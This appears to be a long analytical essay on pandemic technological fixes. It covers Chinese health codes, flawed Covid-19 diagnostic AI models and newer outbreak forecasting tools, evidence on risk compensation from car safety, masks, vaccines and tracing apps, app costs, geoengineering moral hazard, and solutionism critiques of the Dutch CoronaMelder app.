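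China largely abandoned the codes in December 2022, when it ended its policy of stopping every outbreak. The following January, a government epidemiologist estimated that about 80% of the population had been infected. One American study estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people over 30 in two months, far above the official toll.

This tested whether the time gained through enforcement had been useful. China had used some of that time to vaccinate most of its people, but only about 40% of those over 80, the group most likely to die, had received a booster. The codes and lockdowns had prevented many deaths for nearly three years, but they could not give anyone immunity. A better vaccination campaign for the elderly during those years would have saved more lives.

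### Algorithms for diagnosis and prognosis

Diagnostic algorithms seemed attractive in early 2020 because laboratory tests were scarce and slow. In February, Hubei province briefly counted patients as confirmed cases based on a chest scan. If a computer could recognise Covid-19 in a scan or X-ray within seconds, hospitals could separate infected patients sooner.

Michael Roberts and colleagues at Cambridge reviewed this work in 2021. They found 2,212 studies from roughly the first nine months of 2020 and kept the 62 that met basic quality standards. None of the 62 described a model fit for use with patients.

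The faults were often simple. Some developers used scans of children as examples of people without Covid-19 and scans of adults as examples of people with it, so a model could score well just by distinguishing children from adults. Others combined public image collections that overlapped, so the same image could appear in both the training and test data. Many teams never tested their model at a hospital that had not supplied any of the training data.

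A similar problem arises when a hospital scans its sickest patients lying down and the rest standing up. An algorithm can learn to recognise the position instead of the disease, and will seem accurate until it is used in a hospital that positions patients differently. Researchers at the University of Washington showed in 2021 that X-ray models relied on shortcuts like this, and that their accuracy dropped sharply on images from other hospitals.

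Laure Wynants and colleagues reviewed a wider range of models and updated their review several times. In the first version, from April 2020, they covered 31 models for predicting who had Covid-19, who might catch it or how ill a patient would become, and judged all of them likely to give misleadingly good results. The last update covered 731 models and tests of existing models. They concentrated on the 606 that predicted risk or the course of the illness, and rated only 29, about 5%, as having a low risk of bias. Two-thirds of the 606 had used too few patients.

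Even the better models were less accurate on new patients. The reviewers measured accuracy as the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who had the outcome, such as death, than to one who did not. Guessing would score 50%. In the sounder studies, newly developed models scored 77–93%, but models that researchers tested on different patients scored 56–78%.

A few algorithms were good enough to use. QCovid, which Oxford researchers developed from the health records of millions of people in England, used details such as age, weight and existing illnesses to estimate a person's risk of dying from Covid-19. In February 2021 the NHS used it to add about 1.7 million people to the list of those advised to shield at home, and moved some 800,000 of them up the queue for a vaccine. The algorithm made both measures better targeted, but it also increased the number of people who were asked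 to change their behaviour.

Even a flawless chest-scan model would have had a limited effect on the epidemic for the same reason. It could have shortened the wait for a laboratory result, but an infected person would still have had to come to hospital and then stay away from others. Many people also have normal-looking lungs in the first days of infection, when they are already infecting others.

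Much of this waste was avoidable. According to Ren, Manjari Mahajan, a global health scholar at The New School, complains that digital technologies often escape the vetting that new vaccines and drugs receive. Vaccine developers had to show that their products worked in tens of thousands of people before selling them, while a team with a chest-scan model could publish a high accuracy figure from its own data within weeks. The team had little reason to look for flaws that would lower that figure.

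### AI in outbreaks since the pandemic

Recent work has moved towards detecting outbreaks and forecasting their course. AI was already fairly good at detection in 2019. HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, issued an alert about pneumonia in Wuhan on 30 December, but rated its seriousness as three out of five. Experts still had to work out that the outbreak mattered, and governments then had to act.

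The World Health Organization launched a new version of its monitoring system in October 2025, with AI tools that search news and other public sources in many languages for signs of an outbreak. Its analysts check what the system finds. This is sensible, since a false alarm can close borders and ruin a harvest, but it means faster software helps only if there are enough people to verify the signals. The system also depends on doctors and journalists being able to report an unusual illness.

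Forecasting has improved more measurably. In June 2025 researchers at Johns Hopkins and Duke described PandemicLLM, which uses a language model to combine case numbers with written information about policies and new variants. In tests on 19 months of American data, it predicted better than existing methods whether Covid-19 hospital admissions would rise or fall over the next one to three weeks. In September 2025 Google researchers described a system that writes forecasting programs, scores them and keeps improving the best ones. It produced 14 programs that predicted Covid-19 admissions more accurately than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been very hard to beat.

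These results are much stronger than those for the chest-scan models, because the researchers compared their forecasts with a respected alternative and with what happened. Both teams tested their systems on past epidemics of a disease that had already produced years of data. Forecasting is harder in the first weeks of a new disease, when forecasters may know almost nothing about who is infected or how it spreads. In a February 2025 review for *Nature*, Moritz Kraemer and colleagues were optimistic that AI could speed up such work but stressed that it depends on good, representative data.

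A better forecast can reduce the amount of behaviour change needed by improving its timing. If a city learns two weeks earlier that its hospitals will fill up, it may manage with shorter or milder restrictions. But the UK governments had ample warning in the autumn of 2020 and still acted late. More accurate predictions would not have removed the political difficulty of closing shops before the wards were full.

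### How each technology fares under the three rules

Sarewitz and Nelson assess a technology by whether it contains the link from cause to effect, whether people can judge its results clearly, and whether it builds on a standard core. The table applies Almudi and colleagues' cautious formula to one plausible set of ratings for the spring of 2020. Each technology is rated as a remedy for the epidemic, and other people might rate some of them differently.

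| Technology | Cause and effect | Standard core | Clear testing | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | High | Medium | High | 0.74 |
| Quarantine apps | Low | High | Medium | 0.36 |
| Chest-image models | Low | Medium | High | 0.36 |
| Health codes | Low | Medium | Low | 0.18 |

Vaccines rate well because the injection itself protects people, and researchers can count who falls ill in a trial. Their core gets only a medium rating because no regulator had yet approved an mRNA vaccine for general use, although scientists had worked on the method for decades. In hindsight, a high rating would have been fairer.

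Quarantine apps used phones and satellite positioning that already worked, and officials could easily see whether a phone had left home. But the remedy was the person's isolation and everything that made it possible, which the app did not provide. The same applies to health codes. Their rules also varied from city to city, and their effect was hard to separate from that of the surrounding lockdowns.

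The chest-image models show a weakness in the second rule. They rate highly on how clearly people could test them, because a reliable laboratory test can settle whether a patient has Covid-19, yet most developers tested them badly. A forecasting model also rates highly on this rule, because anyone can compare its prediction with the number of patients who arrive. It rates low on cause and effect, since a forecast does not keep anyone out of hospital.

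A policy can succeed despite a low score. China's codes score worst, but they were part of a system that suppressed the virus for almost three years, because the state supplied the guards, tests and legal powers that the technology lacked. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a particular country will benefit much. At the end of 2021, the vaccines would have scored 0.74 in a low-income country, the same as in Britain, even though fewer than one in 25 people in the low-income country had been fully vaccinated.

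## Do technological fixes weaken other efforts?

A technological fix can work as intended and still do little good if it weakens other efforts. Drivers in safer cars may take more risks. A government may buy an app with money it would have spent on sick pay, or delay an unpopular policy because it expects a new technology to make the policy unnecessary. Researchers can study the effect on drivers by counting crashes, but nobody can observe what a government would have done without the technology.

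### Peltzman and the safer car

Risk compensation is when people take less care because they feel better protected. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case that this happens by studying American car safety rules of the 1960s. The rules required seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*.

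Peltzman's 1975 paper, *The effects of automobile safety regulation*, starts from engineering studies, which implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without the required safety devices. Those studies did not account for changes in how people drove. But drivers weigh the benefits of speed, such as a shorter journey, against the danger, so some will drive faster if a crash becomes less likely to kill them. Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the rules, compared this with the actual number, and concluded that drivers' responses had cancelled almost all of the benefit. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents.

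The size of the response matters a great deal. As a simplification,

deaths = number of crashes × chance that a crash kills someone.

If deaths would be 20% higher without the devices, the devices cut the chance of death in a crash by a sixth. Drivers would then have to crash 20% more often to cancel the benefit. If they crash only 5% more often, deaths still fall by 12.5%, and the devices keep three-quarters of their effect.

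Most later researchers found a much smaller response than Peltzman did. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that several others had found substantial reductions in deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the devices' engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied US mandatory seat belt laws and found no significant evidence that belted drivers killed more people outside their cars.

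Racing drivers are an exception. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* reports that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. But racing drivers earn a living by going as fast as they dare, so one would expect them to show this effect more than almost anyone else, and the result is weak evidence about ordinary drivers.

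In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his own paper "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still defends the basic idea, and says the continuing debate is about how large the response is in particular cases. That seems right. *Frequent mandatory COVID-19 testing may increase risky behavior* describes a large and mixed literature in which risk compensation generally offsets only part of a safety measure's direct benefit.

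Taking more risks because one is better protected isn't always a mistake. A driver who gets home sooner at no greater risk to himself has gained something, and a good substitute should allow people to relax. The extra risk is a problem when people overestimate their protection or when somebody else bears the risk. Weinberg's padded car protected the drunk driver but not pedestrians. Similarly, a person who is careless about an infectious disease can infect others.

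### Masks and vaccination

Early in the pandemic, some people worried that masks would give wearers a false sense of security and lead them to neglect other precautions, an effect called risk compensation. In *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 47 papers on the question for the UK Health Security Agency. They found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation. They rated only nine of the papers as high quality and did not combine the results into a single estimate.

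Whether people kept less distance around masks depended partly on the type of experiment. In ten of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance when somebody wore a mask, but in five of six field experiments they kept the same distance or more. Most of the laboratory participants moved a slider on a screen or met computer-generated figures in virtual reality, with no risk of infection. In all but one of the field experiments, people did not know they were being studied, and four of the six measured distance with electronic sensors. The field results are therefore a better guide to behaviour in a queue, even though the laboratory gave researchers more control.

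One laboratory experiment also compared both conditions, masked and unmasked, with the distance that people kept when masks were not an issue. Participants stayed further than usual from people without masks but came no closer than usual to people with them. Without that comparison, researchers might have concluded that participants were less careful around people with masks, when they were in fact more careful around people without them.

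Mask rules may have had more effect on whether people went out. In five of ten natural experiments, which compared places or periods with different rules, people left home more when a mask rule was in force. In four there was no change, and in one people went out less. Some of the extra outings may be risk compensation, but governments often introduced mask rules so that people could go back to shops and trains.

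The evidence on vaccination is better because one study followed a very large group over time. In *COVID-19 vaccination, risk-compensatory behaviours, and contacts in the UK*, Buckell, Jones and colleagues (2023) analysed reports from 161,309 adults under 65 between October 2020 and September 2021. They included only people who were eventually vaccinated, since those who never were may differ in many ways, and looked for a change in behaviour around each person's first dose. Participants reported their own behaviour on ten measures, including physical contact, visits and travel to work.

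Overall, Buckell and colleagues found no lasting change after a person's own vaccination. For example, the probability of reporting physical contact with a child from another household was rising by 4.8 percentage points per 100 days before the first dose and by 4.7 points afterwards. People were meeting more as the year went on, but vaccination did not speed this up.

They did find, after adjusting for changes in official restrictions, that people took more risks as vaccination spread through the wider population. This makes sense if people were judging the danger around them and not just their own immunity. But this finding is less reliable than the one for personal vaccination, because vaccination coverage rose over the same months in which the weather improved and people grew tired of staying in. For personal vaccination, people of the same age could be compared because they received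 their first doses on different dates.

Other studies found the opposite for individuals. *Why Do We Not Wear Masks Anymore during the COVID-19 Wave?* reports from a survey in Taiwan that vaccination made residents less inclined to take personal precautions. Italy's Green Pass was a certificate that gave its holder access to certain premises. *An unintended consequence of COVID-19 immunity passports* compares how long people spent in those premises before and after Italy introduced the pass, and reports that the risk of exposure rose. A pass may encourage more risk-taking than vaccination alone, because holders may take an official document as assurance that going in is safe.

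Research on testing shows how much study design can matter. Millest and colleagues cite a survey at two large American universities in which students who took more tests also went to more risky events, such as large indoor gatherings. This does not establish that testing encouraged risk-taking, because students who planned to go to a party had a good reason to get tested. They also cite a randomised trial in which telling people the result of an antibody test, whether positive or negative, did not significantly change their precautions. The trial involved a different kind of test, so it does not refute the survey, but only the trial can rule out the possibility that people took more tests because they were going to parties.

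### Did app users take less care?

The two main studies of contact-tracing apps reached opposite conclusions. *Mobile health technology as a solution to self-control problems* (Shoji, Cato and colleagues, 2022) studied COCOA, the Japanese app, by surveying 4,379 people, 637 of whom had installed it. Respondents reported how long they spent away from home on a typical day off, before and after the app came out. The study then compared the change among users with the change among similar non-users. Installing the app reduced the chance of spending more than two hours out by 5.9 percentage points.

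Most users had never received a warning, so Shoji and colleagues suggest that they stayed at home more to avoid getting one, which could mean missing work, worrying about their health and facing suspicion from coworkers. They also suggest that some people installed the app partly to discipline themselves. In line with this account, the reduction was about 9 to 11 percentage points among people with below-average self-control who had not been near a known case, and less than one point among those with above-average self-control.

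The finding is stranger because a software error stopped COCOA's Android version from sending warnings to its users from late September 2020 until February 2021. The government disclosed the error only in February. If the estimate is right, the app kept people at home during months when many copies could not have warned anybody.

This result calls for caution because people reported their own behaviour and had to remember what they did a year earlier. Before the pandemic, about 82% of users had also spent more than two hours out on a day off, compared with 76% of non-users, even after the researchers weighted the two groups to look alike. By December 2020 the figure was 59% for both, so users may simply have had more outings to give up. Shoji and colleagues ran several checks on their result, but only a randomised trial could exclude this explanation.

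In *The technology-behavioral compensation effect*, Wolf, Trang and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in several waves and found that those who thought their app was very useful, or who used it actively, cut back on distancing and other precautions after adopting it. This is awkward for governments, which wanted people to believe in the app and use it actively.

Both findings could be true. Shoji and colleagues estimated the average effect of installing an app that few Japanese people used, while Wolf and colleagues identified the users most likely to feel safe. Someone who dreads a warning will go out less, and someone who is reassured by not getting one may go out more. *The role of mobile health technologies in promoting COVID-19 prevention* cites a survey of 349 people in Germany in which users of tracing apps were less worried about Covid-19 than non-users, though this doesn't show that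 they were less careful.

A simple comparison of users and non-users would probably make tracing apps look more effective than they were. In Germany, the people most likely to use a tracing app already took fewer risks, according to the Hertie School's *Why are Germany's Covid-19 tracking apps not used more?*. *Predicting Public Uptake of Digital Contact Tracing During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that people in Singapore who had already changed more of their habits were more likely to use TraceTogether.

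Even mild risk compensation could cancel the benefit of a weak fix. Suppose that 28% of people use an app that lowers R by 2%, and that everyone mixes at random. If users then increase their contacts by about 7%, R returns to where it started. It would take far more risk-taking to cancel the benefit of a vaccine that prevents most deaths. The design of the app may also limit risk compensation, since *How to Make COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps work* (2020) describes an online experiment in which telling people that they were taking too many risks made them more cautious.

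### What the apps cost

The NHS app for England and Wales cost about £35 million in 2020–21, according to *NHS COVID-19 App* (2023), a reply to a fact-checker from the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The fact-checker had asked about a social media claim that the app cost £37 billion, which is roughly the two-year budget for all of NHS Test and Trace in England. Most of that budget went on testing.

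Nobody knows the app's full cost. When Full Fact, another fact-checking organisation, asked the UK Health Security Agency, the agency said it could not separate spending on the app from other work because staff and contracts covered several projects. It did identify £5.6 million of direct costs between October 2021 and March 2023. The total was probably in the tens of millions. If it was £50 million, and the app averted a million cases, as the central estimate suggests, the cost was £50 per case averted.

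Med-Tech News' *Just 14% of lateral flow tests registered by Test and Trace* gives the National Audit Office's breakdown of Test and Trace spending, which the table lists alongside the app. The figure for isolation payments is a rough calculation that multiplies the about 570,000 people paid in England by £500. It excludes the scheme's running costs.

| Item | Spending | Period |
|---|---|---|
| NHS app | £35 million | 2020–21 |
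| Isolation payments in England | About £285 million | September 2020–February 2022 |
| Tracing | £0.9 billion | 2020–21 |
| Identifying and containing local outbreaks | £1.8 billion | 2020–21 |
| Testing | £10.4 billion | 2020–21 |
| Test and Trace as a whole | £13.5 billion | 2020–21 |

The app cost about a quarter of 1% of what Test and Trace spent that year. Testing cost nearly 300 times as much as the app. A country would have needed testing with or without an app, so combining the two costs overstates what the app cost.

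Australia's COVIDSafe was cheaper than the NHS app but much worse value. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Failed COVIDSafe app deleted* (2022) puts the cost at more than A$21 million, including over A$10 million for development and A$7 million for advertising. People registered 7.9 million times, but fewer than 800 users agreed to upload their data for tracing. The app found two infected people whom human tracers had missed. The minister who announced these figures belonged to a party that had just defeated the government responsible for the app, but the figures are consistent with the evaluation in New South Wales.

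### Would the money have gone to social measures?

Jacobin's *High-Tech Pandemic Solutions Don't Save Lives. They Just Boost Profits* says governments incurred a "severe opportunity cost" by choosing technology over human tracers, paid quarantine and free masks. It calls the apps "technology theater" that distracted the public from measures that would have worked.

The NHS app had a small financial opportunity cost. The £35 million would have paid for 70,000 isolation payments of £500, or about one for every eight that England made. Those payments might well have helped, but they would not have transformed the system. In Australia, A$21 million would have covered 14,000 of the A$1,500 payments available to workers who had to isolate without sick leave. Those payments would very probably have achieved at least as much as COVIDSafe did.

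Calculations of what else the money for an app could have bought don't show that a government would have bought it. Showing displacement would require evidence that ministers rejected or cut a social measure because they were paying for an app, which could come from a budget document or testimony from the officials who made the choice. Researchers could also compare spending on tracers and isolation support in similar places that did and did not launch an app, before and after the launch.

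England's budget is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that paying for an app leaves too little money for other measures. The National Audit Office's *Test and trace in England* (2021) shows that Test and Trace left £8.7 billion of its first-year budget unspent, nearly 250 times the cost of the app. Test and Trace told the auditors that this was mainly because demand for tests was lower than expected. Isolation payments were low and hard to claim, but not because the app had caused a shortage of money.

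There is better evidence that a national system displaced local ones. The National Audit Office's *The government's approach to test and trace in England* (2020) found that the government's business case had not considered other localised models. According to ICAEW's *Test and trace in England falls short despite £22bn budget*, officials did not write the business case until September 2020, months after choosing a model that left out local public health teams. In *Response to second NAO report on NHS Test and Trace*, de Gruchy (2021), writing as president of the Association of Directors of Public Health, complained that the government had been slow to delegate tracing to councils. Meanwhile, the programme was paying for contact-centre staff it did not fully use.

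The choice between call centres and council tracers was about how to organise people, and neither is a technological fix. The £35 million for the app had little to do with that choice. Critics reasonably object to centralisation and private contracts, but their objection does not show that the app replaced social measures.

It is harder to rule out that technological fixes draw attention away from other efforts. Ministers and journalists have limited time, and in the spring of 2020 they spent a lot of it on Bluetooth contact-tracing apps. But England launched its human tracing service on 28 May, four months before the national app. The delay in introducing isolation payments until September fits the critics' account, but it could also be explained by the government's dislike of the cost of sick pay. The app may even have helped campaigners, because it added to the number of people who were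 asked to isolate but could not claim.

### Waiting for a way to cool the planet

Climate policy is the most discussed area in which a technology might lead governments to delay other efforts. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, most likely with fine particles in the upper atmosphere, but it would not remove carbon dioxide. The prospect of such a remedy could weaken efforts to cut greenhouse-gas emissions, an effect called mitigation deterrence.

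Many writers call this a moral hazard, a term from insurance, where someone with fire cover may take less care with matches. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) says supporters typically present the technology as an emergency measure that would give more time for faster emissions cuts, which is also Weinberg's argument. It warns that using the technology would change how climate action works and introduce a new moral hazard. The hazard can arise before any government deploys the technology. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes research that is still mostly modelling, with some small outdoor experiments, so for now any weakening of efforts to cut emissions has to come from the promise of the technology rather than its use.

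Almost everyone in the debate agrees that solar geoengineering should not replace emissions cuts, but they disagree about what counts as replacing them. Suppose a government decides how much to cut by comparing the cost of cutting each tonne of carbon dioxide with the damage that tonne would do. If cooling halved the damage, the government would have reason to make smaller or slower cuts. Some economists would call that a sensible adjustment, while a critic would say that geoengineering was replacing emissions cuts. Slower cuts would also leave more carbon dioxide in the air, so later generations would have to keep the cooling going for longer and would face rapid warming if it stopped.

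### Experiments on solar geoengineering

Most experiments have found that learning about solar geoengineering does not reduce people's support for cutting emissions, and in some it increased that support. In one of the first, published in 2016, Christine Merk and colleagues gave more than 650 people in Germany the chance to put real money towards reducing emissions. Those who had first learned about injecting particles into the atmosphere contributed more than those who had not. The data suggested that they saw the technology as a threat, which gave them another reason to want emissions reduced.

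In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and Kian Mintz-Woo reported a larger experiment with 2,284 Americans. They measured donations to climate charities, clicks on petition links and stated support for a carbon tax. Information about solar geoengineering had no significant effect on any of these, and a further statistical test provided evidence against a sizeable effect in either direction. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary opinion survey because participants gave up money they had earned.

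Removing carbon dioxide from the air may be different. In a 2017 study of 984 American adults, Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues told some participants about various ways of doing it. Participants who read about several of these methods saw climate change as less threatening, which lowered their support for policies to cut emissions. The pattern was stronger among conservatives. In some cases, other effects partly offset it. Removal may be more reassuring than spraying particles into the sky because it sounds more like a cure.

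Economists also use games played for money. In *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023) studied groups whose members could cooperate to avoid a shared loss and could also deploy a risky technology to protect themselves. In a controlled experiment with a similar game, average investment in mitigation rose when players had the option of solar geoengineering, possibly because they cooperated so that nobody would be tempted to use it.

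### From individuals to governments

These experiments test whether ordinary people become less willing to cut emissions just after reading a page about geoengineering. They cannot show what governments and firms would do, because the participants aren't protecting a coal business, facing an election or lobbying. An oil company could cite a future cooling programme as a reason to delay a carbon tax even if most voters still wanted the tax. A government that expects a rival to cool the planet may see less reason to cut its own emissions. The experiments also measure reactions within minutes, whereas deterrence would build up over decades as the technology became familiar and less frightening.

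Talbot Andrews and colleagues reported in 2022 on a game that separated leaders from citizens. Citizens kept contributing to mitigation when a "policymaker" used geoengineering. But the policymakers expected them to stop, a response known as moral hazard, and so avoided the technology even when it would have left everyone better off. The policymakers were participants playing a role, so we can't infer how a finance minister would behave, but the game shows that a leader's decision can depend on a mistaken belief about the public.

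Historical evidence is more direct about governments, but less controlled. In 2020 Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson traced how successive technological promises, including capturing carbon at power stations and later removing it from the air, had accompanied international climate targets. They argued that each promise made it easier to put off deep emissions cuts. The record fits their argument, but it would also fit governments that were already reluctant to act and used whatever excuse was available. SRM360's *Facts and Myths* notes that an effect on emissions would be hard to detect even afterwards, because there is no world without the technology to compare with ours. People once worried that adaptation, such as building flood defences, would weaken efforts to cut emissions, and for the same reason it is still impossible to say whether it did.

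Whether the prospect of a technological fix weakens other efforts should depend on the type of fix. The prospect of a vaccine gave people a reason to take care in the meantime. But solar geoengineering would cool the planet after the emissions had happened, so its prospect gives a government an excuse to emit now and deal with the heat later. This suggests that evidence from vaccines will not transfer easily to the climate, and that it is reasonable to worry about geoengineering deterring emissions cuts, even though experiments on individuals have mostly failed to find this effect.

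Other climate technologies can make hard policies easier to pass. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation* discusses American advocates who turned to clean technology after Congress failed to pass a cap on emissions, so the promise of technology did not cause that failure. The essay argues that cheaper clean energy could not replace regulation, since existing coal plants would often still be cheaper to run, but that it would reduce the cost of regulating and so make a law easier to pass.

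## Were contact-tracing apps a substitute for public health or an aid to it?

Critics accused governments of turning to contact-tracing apps to avoid the harder work of testing people, hiring tracers and supporting isolation. Defenders replied that the apps were only an addition to that work. Both sides can point to evidence, because an app can replace one measure while depending on another. The Oxford group, for example, wanted an app to reduce the need for lockdowns, but its app was useless unless people isolated.

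### The charge of solutionism

Morozov applied his idea of solutionism to the pandemic in an essay for *The Guardian* in April 2020. He distinguished "punitive" solutionists, who use surveillance to enforce rules, from "progressive" ones, who hope an app with the right information will nudge people into behaving well. He thought both avoided the same political questions about why the crisis had done so much damage. He predicted that the pandemic would "supercharge the solutionist state", in a passage that *Corona Solutionism Misses the Point* (Blay, 2020) quotes and disputes. He also expected governments to treat technology as the default answer to later crises.

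Most governments have since switched their apps off, so the apps did not become permanent. Morozov mainly predicted that ministers would get into the habit of turning to technology first, and it is harder to say whether they will do so in the next emergency.

Linnet Taylor, who studies data and justice at Tilburg University, argued in the summer of 2020 that rich countries chose apps when they lacked tests, equipment and trained tracers (*There Is an App for That*, Taylor, 2021). She found that, whatever their designers intended, the apps were useful to governments even if they traced nobody. Developing an app gave officials and engineers something constructive to do, distracted attention from the government's failures, and supported the claim that testing and human tracing, which the country could not provide, were unnecessary.

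Her best evidence is a Dutch newspaper interview from April 2020. Sjaak de Gouw, who spoke for the local health services on infectious disease, asked what the rationale was for extensive testing and said, "You do not prevent infections that way." This shows that a senior official played down testing while his government was planning an app that would depend on it, but not that the government wanted an app because it could not test people.

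Ferretti and colleagues, however, wanted people to use the app alongside distancing and other measures, so Taylor overstates their claim when she writes that they presented apps as the only way to stop the disease once it had spread out of control. She is more accurate in saying that proponents largely left out human tracers. The Oxford paper described the app's core function as replacing a week of manual tracing with instant signals.

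Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard and her colleagues criticised pandemic policy more broadly, after comparing 18 countries. Jasanoff, Hilgartner and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative Covid Response*, found that weak public health systems, economic inequality and distrust of government had hampered the response. Harvard Kennedy School lists five "fallacies" that they identified:

1. A playbook can manage a plague.
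2. Politics takes a back seat to policy in an emergency.
3. Success and failure are clear and easy to measure objectively.
4. Scientific advisers enable politicians to choose the best policies.
5. People distrust public health advice because they are scientifically illiterate.

Two of the fallacies on the list apply to apps, although the list is not about them. Someone who refused an app may have understood Bluetooth well but distrusted the government. A government that had not decided what an app was for could later choose a measure of success that the app was sure to meet, which is roughly what happened in the Netherlands.

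### Who took part in the design

Susan Landau, a cybersecurity expert at Tufts University, accepts that apps can reduce transmission but objects to who designed them, a complaint summed up in the title of her MIT Technology Review interview, *Pandemic tech left out public health experts*. *Digital exposure tools* (Landau, 2021) points out that advice to isolate means something very different to a low-paid worker who cannot work from home than to someone who can. Engineers testing Bluetooth signals may miss this difference, which contact tracers learn about by talking to people on the phone.

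Maria Carnovale volunteered for a non-profit that had built a contact-tracing system. In the Bangkok Post article *What happened to digital contact tracing apps?*, she recalls that most of the health officials the non-profit met did not seem prepared to use such apps, "but governments wanted them anyway". *Techno-Political Promises of Pandemic Management* (2023), based on interviews with 21 experts in five developed countries, also concludes that the appeal of a technological solution created political pressure to trace contacts by app.

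Some public health experts were involved, such as the epidemiologists at Oxford who proposed the British app and advised the health service on it. But an epidemiologist who models an outbreak knows different things from a nurse who has spent years persuading patients to name their contacts. The critics have a good case that the nurse's kind of knowledge was missing, though a few accounts are too little evidence to tell how common this was.

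### How the Dutch app changed its purpose

The best-documented case is CoronaMelder, the Dutch app. *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow* (Siffels and Sharon, 2024) traces the government's stated purpose for the app through official letters, debates and reports. It finds that this purpose changed while the plan to build a phone app stayed the same.

| Period in 2020 | Problem the app was meant to solve | Measure of success |
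|---|---|---|
| Early April | Human tracers had too much work | 60% of people using the app |
| Late April | The same, but also slow warnings, missed contacts and too little information about the virus's spread | Unsettled |
| May–October | Human tracing was too slow and missed contacts | None set in advance |
| October–December | The same | Warning people sooner than tracers did |

The Dutch health minister, Hugo de Jonge, announced the plan for apps on 7 April, saying they were needed to support the normal work of the municipal health services. Those services could not trace enough contacts, which was an obstacle to ending the lockdown. The announcement surprised even the services' directors. Within a week, 61 scholars and other experts had written an open letter urging the government to say which problem it wanted to solve, and to keep open the option of having no app.

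On 18 and 19 April the ministry held an "appathon", a public event where experts tested companies' prototypes. The moderator asked the health services' director what an app could do that his staff could not. The director said it could warn people immediately and reach strangers, such as a fellow diner in a restaurant. These had been extra benefits, but by the summer the minister, De Jonge, was presenting them as the app's purpose. In May his advisory committee objected that the official requirements seemed to be written for one particular solution. De Jonge replied by restating the newer purpose, and in July the committee adopted that purpose.

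By November only 22.5% of the population had downloaded the app. Even if all of them used it, the app could detect at most about 5% of contacts by the adoption-squared rule. The minister now judged the app by speed, and reported that 99.8% of the people it warned had not yet had a call from a tracer. This is a poor measure of success because it does not show whether those people were infected or stayed at home, and it would have risen to 100% if the health services had stopped phoning contacts altogether.

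### Thin and thick solutionism

Siffels and Sharon argue that most critics define solutionism too "thinly", as the belief that a simple technology can solve a complex social problem. That definition is little more than a new name for a technological fix. In their "thick" version, people start with a technology and then redefine the problem until the technology fits it. Researchers have to follow the problem over time to detect this.

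Siffels and Sharon borrow part of this argument from Morozov and part from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who studied how scientists construct facts. Latour thought a constructed fact could still be true, and wanted people to ask how to construct facts well. Siffels and Sharon similarly accept that somebody always has to define a public problem. In their view, a government does this well if it deliberates carefully and considers other definitions and remedies.

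The two notions lead to different tests. Good evidence that an app prevented infections would answer a thin critic, who doubts that it can work. It would not answer a thick critic, who objects to how the government chose the app, because a bad choice can succeed by luck. An app might also fail even if the government compared it fairly with the alternatives.

Siffels and Sharon describe three harms from this way of making decisions. It bypasses democratic debate, gives technology companies influence over public policy, and leaves the original problem as an "orphan" that nobody is solving. In the Dutch case that problem was a shortage of tracers, partly the result of earlier budget cuts. In August 2020 the health services in Amsterdam and Rotterdam cut back contact tracing because they were short of staff. The services later developed a second app, GGD Contact, to help tracers collect information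 about contacts. It came out in mid-2021, many months after CoronaMelder, and attracted far less attention.

The change of purpose is well documented, but Siffels and Sharon go too far in saying that slow and incomplete tracing were not problems that needed solving before the app came along. Ferretti and colleagues had published their argument about speed a week before de Jonge's announcement, so the problem had already been identified, even though the ministry was late to adopt it as a justification.

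A government may also have good reasons to change its aims as it learns what a tool can do. Siffels and Sharon acknowledge that policymakers often work out their ends and means together, but reply that in the Netherlands the influence ran only from the app to the problem. This is a fair distinction. The ministry never seriously reconsidered whether to have an app, which is the strongest point against it.

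The evidence on the orphan problem is weaker. CoronaMelder cost €23 million, but that money might not otherwise have paid for tracers. Siffels and Sharon also acknowledge that GGD Contact may have come late because it handled the names of contacts, which raised harder privacy problems.

### The power of Apple and Google

The Dutch ministry had to give up its original purpose for the app once it decided to use Apple and Google's system. Helping contact tracers required sharing personal data with them, and mapping the spread of the virus required central records. The system allowed neither, so the two companies helped determine what the app was for as well as how it stored data.

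French ministers wanted a centralised app and asked Apple to let it use Bluetooth while an iPhone was locked. Cédric O, the digital minister, said France wanted a "sovereign European health solution". Apple refused, and the government launched the app without its help. Britain abandoned its centralised app after a trial in which it recognised 75% of Android phones but only 4% of iPhones. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, complained that the app would not work because Apple would not change its system.

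Critics of the companies' role can accept that the system protected privacy and still object that two unelected firms could overrule governments on public health, and could one day use the same power for a worse purpose. Lanzing, Lievevrouw and Siffels (2022), in *It Takes Two to Techno Tango*, add that the public use of this private infrastructure received little scrutiny. *Contact tracing apps and solutionism* praises the companies for listening to privacy campaigners and calls it disappointing that several governments preferred central storage, but warns that the firms could change their policy "on a whim".

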